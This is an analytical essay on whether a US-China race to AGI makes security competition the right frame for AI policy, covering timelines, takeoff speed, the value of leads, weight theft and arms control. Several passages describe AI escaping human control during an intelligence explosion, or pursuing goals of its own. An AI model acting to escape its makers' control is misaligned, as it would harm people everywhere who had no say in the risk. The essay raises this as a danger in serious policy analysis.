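# Does a race to AGI make security competition with China the right frame for AI policy?

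## The question and the terms it turns on

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030. Since then American officials and technology companies have increasingly described AI as a race between the United States and China. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips. Part of the motive, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, was a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Some people conclude from that belief that AI policy is above all a contest with China and that other aims should give way to it. Some critics answer that nobody can forecast the speed of AI progress well enough to base policy on it. Others accept the forecasts but say that racing would leave the country that races worse off.

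People who agree about China can still disagree on this question because they expect AI to develop differently. Two hypothetical officials in Washington, Ellis and Grant, both regard China as a serious rival and read the same intelligence reports. Ellis expects AI systems to take over the work of improving AI within a few years, and expects whoever is ahead then to stay ahead. Grant expects AI to spread the way electricity did, usefully and unevenly, over decades. Their superior asks each of them to rank five policies.

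| Policy | Ellis | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | 1st: they hold back the rival when it matters most | 5th: they cost sales and push China to make its own chips |
| Faster permits for power and data centres | 2nd: bigger training runs, sooner | 2nd: cheaper AI for everyone |
| Talks with Beijing | 3rd: an accident with very powerful AI would hurt both sides | 4th: useful, no more urgent than other diplomacy |
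| Safety testing before release | 4th: delay is affordable only once the lead is secure | 3rd: it catches misuse and builds trust among buyers |
| Wider use of AI in firms and government | 5th: it can wait | 1st: this is where the advantage comes from |

They agree on permits, though for different reasons. Their main disagreement is about chips and adoption, and their beliefs about China don't explain it.

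Both have counterparts in real life. According to Transformer, policy circles under President Biden adopted the ideas that human-level AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever had it first seize lasting dominance, and the administration's strategy then settled on chips as the chokepoint. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. This is close to Ellis's reason for placing testing fourth. Under President Trump, the adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", described victory as a world that runs on American technology. Grant could also cite *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, in which Horowitz and Kahn argue that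 Washington should put its effort into practical investment and rapid adoption.

A forecast about AI does not settle the whole ranking. Someone could share all of Ellis's expectations about speed but doubt that anyone will be able to control the result, and so put talks and testing first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion along this line. Its "dominance doctrine" and "extinction doctrine" largely agree on how fast and how far AI will go, but disagree about whether its makers will stay in control of it. Grant belongs to the paper's "replacement doctrine", on which AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power. Even for chips, a forecast does not settle which policies matter. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the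 idea that if powerful AI is near, policy on chip production comes too late to matter. After a commenter objected, its author conceded that export controls, as distinct from production policy, probably would matter.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent humans across cognitive tasks and can act on its own over long periods. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a similarly demanding definition. Looser definitions are also common. Amadori and colleagues, for example, apply the term to systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform.

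Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every cognitive field. Since September 2026 the term has also had a second, official meaning in the US. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes an executive order that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", and gives the new term the old statutory definition. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, including software that suggests films. When the White House speaks of a dialogue with China on superintelligence, it may therefore mean AI of any sort.

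Timelines are beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect it to happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research further.

"Far beyond human level" is hard to observe, so Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, proposes measuring takeoff by physical technology. In her scenario, AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The speed of takeoff is then the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself in software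 for some months while little changes in the physical world, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, weeks or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the feedback loop also needs robots, factories and chip plants, so it runs more slowly, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science might make research modestly faster or might be needed just to keep it from stagnating.

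Her example also shows why short timelines do not imply a fast takeoff, since all three views start from the same date. AGI could arrive in 2028 while drug trials still take as long as patients take to recover, chip plants still take years to build, and hospitals and armies still buy things no faster than before. Cotra thinks that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI soon and a transformed world much later. She points out that some of the gap comes from how AGI is defined, because a lower bar means that AGI comes sooner and the distance from there to superintelligence is longer.

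Timelines and takeoff speed may still be correlated, but researchers disagree about the direction. Cotra expects slower takeoffs to go with longer timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise supposes that if AI research is not fully automated until 2045, progress afterwards will probably be slower than if automation had come early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, partly because there are only a handful of leading laboratories today, which makes it easier to coordinate a slower pace now than later. Either way, learning that AGI is three years off would provide some evidence about takeoff speed without settling it.

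A lead is the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually counted in months. The definition is hard to apply. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* on which capabilities a country leads, by how much and for how long. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had written that American firms can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. When Qian went to Washington, she reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, people told her they wanted a bigger lead so that they would feel easier about slowing down. She asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured suggested to her that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better", a target that can never be met.

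The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to let its holder dominate all other states. It comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff makes such an advantage easier to imagine, since a few months' lead in AI might then become a lead of centuries in weapons, but it does not guarantee one. If one state's AI goes from human level to superintelligence between January and June, and a rival's does the same between March and August because the rival stole the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves), both takeoffs are fast, but quite possibly neither state can dominate the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the distance between competitors may be what counts. AI at level 30 might overwhelm an opponent at level 15 but be of little use against one at level 29. They add that a state holds an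 advantage only while it controls the AI that confers it, and that control is especially easy to lose during an intelligence explosion.

A decisive advantage also may not require AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that AI short of AGI could confer one if it were strong enough in the right fields. "AGI" is a convenient name for what people fear, but the fear does not strictly depend on AGI.

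### Three claims about China

With these terms in hand one can separate three claims that speeches and strategy papers tend to run together.

The competitor claim is that China competes with the United States in AI. Hardly anybody disputes it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, names the two countries as the only major players in the AI economy in an interview published as Homeland Security Newswire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*

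The race claim is that this competition has a finish line. Furman, in the same interview, says there is no finish line and so no such thing as winning. He compares the leading laboratories to makers of a car whose top speed goes from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. He says racing drivers will care about the extra speed, as people who use AI for cybersecurity and some frontier research will care about better models, but a car that does 100 is enough for nearly everyone else.

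Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate why a race needs a finish line by remarking in a footnote that "there is no GDP race". Countries constantly compare their national incomes, and governments lose power over the comparison, but no level of income ends the contest and makes the ranking permanent. A country that comes second this year can come first in twenty years' time, and it will have been getting richer in the meantime. A decisive strategic advantage would be different, because whoever reached it could prevent the others from ever catching up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call such an endpoint a goal state, and they say it is not clear what else could serve as one. Without the possibility of such an advantage, they note, losing would be much less terrible, since the countries behind could not be dominated, at least if they stood together, and might catch up later.

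How much a delay matters depends on whether the competition has a goal state. If it doesn't, a safety test that holds up a model for six months delays that model's benefits by roughly six months. If it does and the rival is five months behind, the same test could let the rival reach the goal first, and the leader could lose everything. So arguments that competition with China leaves no room for safety rules depend on the race claim, and the competitor claim is not enough to support them.

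Speed can matter without AGI, but the stakes are then too low to put it above everything else. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the government, describe possible futures without superintelligence in which the United States and China still run a "diffusion race". The systems that spread first become the infrastructure that other countries build on, and they carry their makers' values and standards. The US government's *AI Action Plan* also describes a race for the largest AI "ecosystem". Early adoption can lock customers in, which is a sound reason for some haste. But a country that has bought the wrong system can replace it, at a cost, and a country that has lost market share is still independent. Horowitz and Kahn call the contest a marathon rather than a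 sprint, which is good advice about effort, but the iterative progress they describe has no finish line.

The frame claim is that rivalry with China should be the basis on which a government chooses and ranks its AI policies. One can accept the other two claims and reject this one. For example, someone might think that the race has a finish line but that hurrying towards it is the most likely way to lose control of AGI. Bauschard accepts the competitor claim and much of the policy that goes with it. He thinks that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter attack, but he does not think anyone has shown how a marginal lead in AI models becomes military domination.

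A frame affects policy mostly by shaping what people count as a reason. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times by Transformer's count and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Copyright policy ordinarily weighs the interests of authors, publishers and the public, but within this frame protecting authors becomes a disadvantage in competing with China. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, complain that preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that one should ask whose agendas the rivalry serves as well as whether it is the right framing. Her first question is fair, but the answer cannot settle whether the frame is correct, because a company may profit from a belief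 that is true.

### When a frame is rational

It seems reasonable to call security competition the right frame only if its premises are true enough and it leads to better choices than other frames would.

The first condition includes the word "enough" because certainty is neither available nor required. If an argument has four independent premises, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 41%. That is far from proof, but it is ample reason to take a precaution, since people insure their houses against much smaller chances. How likely the premises have to be depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the contest has a real finish line. Let *G* be what rivalry-first policies gain over the best alternative if there is a finish line, and *L* what they lose relative to it if there is none. Rivalry-first policies do better on average when *pG* > (1 −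 *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is nine times the loss, *p* only has to be above 10%.

Much of the security frame's appeal comes from this arithmetic. Ellis needn't be confident that AI will soon improve itself, because even a modest chance of permanent subjection seems to outweigh a near certainty of some wasted money and some friction with trading partners. But *G* is the difference that racing makes in a world with a finish line, not just the value of winning. In that world, AI is also powerful enough to do the most harm if it escapes control, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that hurry makes such an escape more likely. If hurry raises that risk enough, *G* is negative and the frame fails at any value of *p*, so becoming more confident that superintelligence is near would weaken the case for racing.

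The second condition is comparative, so showing that one policy is good doesn't satisfy it. Even if chip controls turn out to be wise, a government that cared mainly about preventing accidents might have adopted them too, to buy time. Faster permits came second on both officials' lists, so they don't count in the security frame's favor either. The frame deserves credit only where it changes the order of policies for the better.

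Sullivan and Feldman offer a practical way to check. They sort possible futures into eight worlds using three yes-or-no questions: whether AI progress leads to superintelligence rather than levelling off for a long while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. A government assesses how each policy would do in the world it thinks most likely, then in the others. It notes which policies work in several worlds, which it could reverse, and which would do damage if its best guess proved wrong. The value of chip controls, for example, varies greatly between worlds. If superintelligence is coming, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. If copying is easy because China has built a workable chip industry of its own, they consider the controls essentially useless.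 If AI levels off and copying is easy, controls might in extreme cases hinder the spread of American systems abroad. The same exercise can test a whole frame, by assessing how the policies it recommends would do in worlds its supporters think unlikely but cannot rule out.

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the probabilities in this exercise change while the government is deciding, because whether China races depends partly on what Beijing sees Washington doing. Transformer reports a small example from the summer of 2025. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government released its *AI Action Plan*, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument, China becomes more likely to race, and there will be more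 evidence for the premise than there was when Washington adopted it.

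## The argument from a race to security competition

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of more than 150 pages on where AI was heading. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" is probably the best-known argument for treating AI as a contest that the United States has to win.

Aschenbrenner thinks a country that fell behind in superintelligence couldn't make up for it elsewhere, as it could with stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, because superintelligence would be the source of all the other weapons. Whoever had it would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce the new weapons in enormous numbers. He suggests that a lead of one to three years could decide a war as completely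 as American technology decided the Gulf War, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner next argued that China could compete, although in 2024 many people in the field thought American chip controls had made that impossible. He thought China could outbuild the United States and steal whatever else it needed. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance, and chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. Electricity would limit the largest training runs before chips did, and in ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, possibly worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but their security was so poor that he expected China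 to steal them.

Two years on, his point about copying looks stronger, though the one about chips looks weaker. He had admitted that nobody knew how many advanced chips China could make. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts the American lead in models at only six to nine months. He says it might be around 18 months without distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from distilling its models, and the 18-month figure is its own guess about a situation nobody has observed. Still, the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips would suggest, and copying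 is a plausible reason.

The remaining steps are about what happens if China wins. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, since robotic police and soldiers would not mutiny. He concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, ideally by about two years, because that lead would also give them time to make their systems safe.

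### Four premises and three supports

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the conclusion, but they set out the reasoning more carefully than most of its supporters have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting on AI mainly with the aim of getting to AGI before others. In practice a racing state avoids anything that would slow its own frontier development and tries to slow everybody else's. They find four premises behind the view that a state should do this:

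1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or some other very powerful AI, soon.
2. An actor that controls AGI while its competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to.

The second premise rests on a chain of effects: AGI automates most labour, large numbers of AGI systems speed up science and the economy, and a state with vastly superior technology and industry can turn them into military force. How large a military advantage the premise requires depends on what "decisive" means. Bostrom meant "complete world domination", but much of Aschenbrenner's chapter is about the lesser ability to crush a particular enemy. If the United States could defeat China but could not stop India and France from keeping their own deterrents and catching up later, it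 would have won a great deal without ending the contest. Bostrom's definition also allows the holder of the advantage to be a company. China enters the argument only with the third and fourth premises.

The argument depends partly on each premise. If AGI is forty years away, there is little reason to hurry now. If no rival is trying to build it quickly, the United States can take its time even if the other premises are true.

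Supporters of racing usually add three further arguments, which support different conclusions. One is that AGI under human control would bring large benefits, such as cures for diseases and faster growth, and that sooner is better. This is a reason to develop AGI quickly, but not a reason to develop it before anyone else, because a cancer drug designed in Shanghai would cure the same cancer.

Another argument concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their makers or users intend. Alignment researchers may need advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing down AI also slows down alignment research, which reduces the safety benefit of caution. This weakens an objection to racing without providing a reason to race. The argument is also weaker than it looks, because researchers need time with each system as well as access to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum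 point out that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is current for half as long, and researchers get half as much out of it before the next one arrives.

The last and most important supporting argument is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. If AI can take over AI research, AGI may come soon after AI begins to help with that research, and a small lead may grow into a large one. This makes each of the first two premises more likely.

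### What the four premises leave out

Even if all four premises are true, they describe a danger but don't show that racing reduces it. Concluding that it does requires three more assumptions, which people seldom mention in speeches about the race.

The argument assumes that the winner of the race can control its own AI. Its second premise is about an actor that *controls* AGI, but a race only decides who *builds* it first. *The AI guys meet national security*, a critique written within about a week of Aschenbrenner's essay, asks why a superintelligence designed by earlier AI systems, and possibly quite alien to us, would care about nationalities, let alone take America's side. It also claims that common sense tells us nobody could control such a thing. Common sense is a poor guide here, and Aschenbrenner does take the difficulty seriously. He describes extreme safety risks during an intelligence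 explosion and would accept a six-month delay in the middle of one to deal with them. But the question is a good one, and insisting that the United States must win does not answer it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country working at a careful pace has a 60% chance of building AGI first and, if it does, an 80% chance of keeping control of it. Its chance of having AGI that it controls is 48%. If hurrying raises the chance of being first to 75% but lowers the chance of keeping control to 60%, the combined chance falls to 45%. The country is then more likely to win the race but slightly less likely to have AGI that it controls. With other numbers, hurrying would improve the combined chance. Judging whether to hurry therefore requires estimating both effects, and most people who argue for racing estimate only one.

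The argument also assumes that racing improves the chance of winning, and it may not. If China responds to American acceleration by accelerating just as much, neither country's odds of coming first change, and both have less time. If a laboratory gains six months by working faster but then loses its model's weights to a spy, it has also gained no advantage over China, and it has brought the dangerous period six months closer for everyone. Aschenbrenner insists on this himself, and his most urgent demand is that the laboratories secure their secrets. Even on his account, speed without security might not help the United States win.

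The final premise is that no other policy can protect the state as well with fewer drawbacks. Aschenbrenner argues for this premise, which many of his followers do not. He rejects an arms-control treaty because a state that cheated would gain too much. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each still had thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, because a state that secretly built a few could threaten everybody else. He thinks that AI would resemble the second case. If a few months' lead is enough for dominance, a government that starts a secret crash programme could become dominant before the others notice. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States was going to win.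 The United States would promise non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

That reasoning is sound if its assumption is true, but the assumption is his own version of the second premise. If a state needed a lead of several years, rather than months, to gain a decisive advantage, a cheat would have to stay hidden for years and the others would have time to respond. The objection to treaties would then lose much of its force, and so would the reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour cooperation, possibly backed by deterrence. They expect a state that understands how dangerous a race is, even for the winner, to want an agreement, whereas Aschenbrenner expects a state that understands the power of AGI to be tempted to break one. The same government would probably have both motives, so much depends on how quickly others could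 detect cheating.

The four premises mostly determine *p*, the probability in the earlier arithmetic that there is a contest worth winning, while the three unstated assumptions determine *G*, what racing gains if there is such a contest. Multiplying the probabilities of all seven assumptions would therefore not give the chance that racing is right.

### Four conclusions that people draw

The programme built on these premises contains at least four separate conclusions, and they do not all need the same support. People who accept some of the premises often talk as though they had to accept the whole programme.

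| Premise | Race | Keep a lead | Deny the rival | Make rivalry the frame for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible soon | Needed | Helpful | Needed if the rival can find substitutes in time | Needed |
| Controlling it first is decisive | Needed | A large advantage is enough | A large advantage is enough | Needed |
| Security depends on who has it | Needed | Needed | Needed, unless the aim is to protect people under the rival's rule | Needed |
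| A rival is racing or will | Needed | The rival need only be able to catch up | The rival need only be able to use what it is denied | Needed |
| The winner controls its AI | Needed | Needed, with more time to achieve it | Not needed | Needed |
| Racing raises the chance of winning | Needed | Not needed | Not needed, but denial must slow the rival | Needed |
| No other policy protects as well | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed across all of AI policy |

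In a 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that democracies should keep their lead in AI and be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, but says that "race" gives the false impression of a finish line. It expects a continuing contest over who shapes the rules for AI, with military advantages along the way. One can hold this view without believing in a decisive strategic advantage. A country that finds weaknesses in computer networks a year before its rivals can repair its own networks and exploit theirs. That head start is useful even if the rivals eventually find the same weaknesses.

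A country that wants a lead does not have to develop AI as fast as possible at home either. Anthropic's Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that failed. A state that put reaching AGI first above every other goal would be unlikely to adopt such a rule, but a state that wanted to stay ahead could adopt it if the resulting delay was shorter than its lead.

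The case for denying the rival what it needs requires even fewer assumptions, and people with very different beliefs can most easily agree on it. Even someone who mainly fears accidents can support chip controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying before the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor that America can control in China's efforts to catch up. But the case depends on timing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered that January, Amodei argues that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. If it arrives in 2045 instead, China will have had time to build its own chip industry.

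The frame claim needs the most support. It requires everything that the case for racing requires, plus a judgement that no other danger from AI is large enough, and different enough in the policies it calls for, to compete with the danger from China. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made that judgement openly in an essay against safety regulation, which Transformer quotes, where he called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The four premises could show that Chinese dominance would be terrible, but not that it is the greatest risk. Showing that requires comparing it with the other risks, most obviously loss of control.

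*How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, compares a "competition" frame with a "caution" frame. In the first, the main concern is which governments and companies are first to benefit from an explosion of new technology. In the second, it is whether anyone develops the technology too fast to do it safely. People who adopt the competition frame will often want to speed up AI in the right country and be tougher on the wrong one, while those who adopt the caution frame will want to discourage haste and build trust between the great powers. Karnofsky takes the outcome Aschenbrenner fears seriously but does not rank it first. He considers AI that pursues goals of its own the worst outcome, followed by a world in which rival states with mature AI struggle for control, which could end with one person ruling permanently.

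Holden Karnofsky suspects that people will overrate the competition frame whatever the evidence. He thinks helping good people beat bad people is more stirring than avoiding a disaster nobody intends, that people are too sure who the good ones are, and that building AI faster is also lucrative and exciting. In a later piece on Cold Takes, he imagines explaining the problem to a friend, who grasps that AI will be enormously powerful, misses why that calls for caution, and rushes to help the right country build it first. This doesn't make the competition frame false, but it is a reason to check whether someone who holds it has considered loss of control and found it less likely, or has never considered it.

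Considering the risk of alignment failure won't produce agreement, though, because estimates of it vary so widely. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically damage the future below 5%, some put it above 95%, and the rest were spread in between. Someone at 5% can reasonably worry most about who builds AGI first, while someone at 95% should hardly care. Karnofsky takes both the race and the alignment risk seriously, and he notes that a cautious person might even favour haste now if it gave one country enough of a lead to slow down later. Aschenbrenner wants something close to this, and his chapter is more cautious than the slogans that resemble it. One such slogan appeared the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, when Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the new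 president in a full-page advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."

### For one's own country or for the world

The argument has two versions, which need different evidence. In the national self-interest version, a state should race because its own security depends on it. In the moral version, a state should race because its victory would be much better for the world. Aschenbrenner moves between them, calling AGI an existential challenge for American national security and also saying that freedom and democracy may not survive the century if China wins.

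Any country can use the self-interested version of the argument. A planner in Beijing can take the four premises, swap the names and conclude that China must race. If the reasoning is good enough to convince Washington, it ought to convince Beijing, and then the fourth premise becomes true because both sides believed the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. This version also gives third countries no reason to take sides. Any foreign power that could dominate the world would put Brazil's independence at risk, for example.

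Brazil might well prefer American dominance to Chinese, but that preference belongs to the moral version of the argument, which needs a judgement about how each state would use its power. Aschenbrenner bases his judgement on modesty, saying that he does not know which values are right and so trusts political systems that can find and correct their mistakes. This is a good argument for democracy, but it fits poorly with letting any single country dominate the rest, since a country that nobody can resist has lost one of the checks that correct its mistakes. He hopes that Americans would hold back, though he calls the temptation terrible.

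Amodei makes the moral case with more qualifications. He wants a coalition of democracies to be predominant in AI. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by Tegmark, says Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente". Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat, because it combines skill in AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. He lists democracies second, because their safeguards depend partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse an unlawful order, and AI tools need very few people to run them. He would therefore arm democracies against autocracies but also ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He also worries that even if several powers held each other in check, each might use AI to ensure that its own people could never be freed. The fate of people in China is a large part of his case, though it would be irrelevant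 to a strictly self-interested United States.

Tegmark argues that the entente is against America's own security interests, regardless of its ethics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also focus on the self-interested version of the argument for racing, because it is less demanding, and say that the same objections defeat the moral version. That is nearly right. If racing only left the United States poorer or less safe, a generous country might still accept that to spare the world a permanent dictatorship, much as countries have gone to war for allies. But an AI that escaped human control would also harm people in other countries, such as Brazil, who had no say in taking the risk.

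## How takeoff speed changes the value of a lead

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI improves while one side is ahead, which is why Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be decisive in an intelligence explosion. That speed depends mostly on what happens once AI does AI research.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

In a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed number of chips, AI systems do all the research. In the first year, they halve the computing power needed to do the same work. The chips can now run twice as many AI systems, which doubles the laboratory's research capacity. If each doubling of efficiency takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the pace keeps rising. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, AI keeps improving AI more and more slowly, with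 the second doubling taking eighteen months and the third twenty-seven.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an equation that economists use for this process. Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI and *C* the computing power available for research, so that *C* × *A* is the size of the AI workforce. The speed at which *A* improves is then proportional to

(*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

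Here λ measures how much a larger workforce helps. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *C* stays fixed, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so the loop speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β.

If the equation is taken literally, *A* becomes infinite on a definite date whenever λ is greater than β. In the first example above, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Ord thinks this is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because each cycle of the loop takes time. He proves that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if that time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months,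 and developing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips could take decades. Ord expects the cycle to reach some minimum length. AI progress might then accelerate for a while, continue at a constant and very high growth rate, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even without an explosion, AI that made AI research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

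Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that the growth of machine intelligence will accelerate for long. He thinks the claim that it will needs extraordinary evidence, and he shows how strong the claim is with a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He is doubtful mainly because ideas usually get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also warns against extending steep curves, citing a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026.

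These cases show that β is well above zero, but not that it is greater than λ. Chips kept improving for those four decades because firms kept adding people and money, whereas in the loop AI would supply the extra effort itself. Thorstad's argument is stronger against growth over many orders of magnitude, which has to stop somewhere. A short burst could still be enough to affect a contest between states, though. Six quick doublings would fall far short of Bostrom's model, but they would make a six-month lead much more valuable.

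### What a lead is worth

If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

A factor of 64 is easiest to interpret as an amount of research labour. With the same chips, the leader would have 64 times as many equally good AI researchers. It does not mean that the leader's AI would be 64 times as clever. Ord points out that the progress of chess programs is roughly a straight line on the usual rating scale but an exponential curve when measured by the odds of winning, and that it is unclear which description is better. How much of the extra research labour could become military power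 is a separate question.

The follower later goes through the same fast growth. Suppose that capability doubles every six months until it reaches some threshold, then doubles every month for six months, then levels off. A leader six months ahead is twice as capable as the follower when it reaches the threshold and 64 times as capable when it levels off. The follower then reaches the threshold itself, and six months later it has caught up. The leader is at least eight times as capable for between six and seven months. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use it during that period, for example by stopping the follower's programme.

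This assumes that the follower develops its own models. Suppose capability is doubling every month, and a follower six months behind steals the weights of a model that the leader finished a month ago. The lag falls from six months to one, and the leader's capability advantage falls from a factor of 64 to a factor of 2. If capability were doubling every six months, the same theft would only reduce the advantage from a factor of 2 to about 1.1. Theft therefore does the most damage when takeoff is fast, which is also when a lead is worth most, so a government that expects a fast takeoff has a strong reason to put security before speed.

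The gap can reopen after a theft because the follower has gained the leader's past work but not its chips. If the leader doubles its capability every month and the follower, with fewer chips, doubles every two months, the leader will be 8 times ahead six months after the theft, unless the follower steals again. The value of a theft also depends on what the follower takes. Stolen weights contain the results of training that the leader has already paid for. Stolen methods may be worth less to a country with small computing clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better methods for the first stage of training have improved efficiency by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.

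A follower can also copy a leader's model without stealing it, by distilling a model that the leader sells. Chhabra guesses that distillation has cut the American lead from 18 months to between six and nine. If capability doubles every six months, that guess implies that the American advantage has shrunk from eightfold to between twofold and threefold.

### Does arriving first matter without a fast takeoff?

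Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that people who talk about an AI race have borrowed the idea from believers in a technological singularity without noticing what it assumes. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but being first gave no one a lasting advantage, and every developed country now has it. Alexander says much the same about cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas America's stealth bombers were only slightly better than its enemies' planes. He thinks AI resembles the stealth bomber unless a hard takeoff occurs, in which case China could go from being six months ahead to having fusion power and starships overnight.

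He then argues that if AI is an ordinary technology, a country that falls behind can steal it and catch up, so there is time for safety work. If AI improves itself overnight, it will be far more advanced before anyone can correct it, and whoever "wins" will probably lose control. People who say both that alignment is a fantasy and that the race leaves no time for it are assuming that AI is an ordinary technology and also that it will improve itself overnight.

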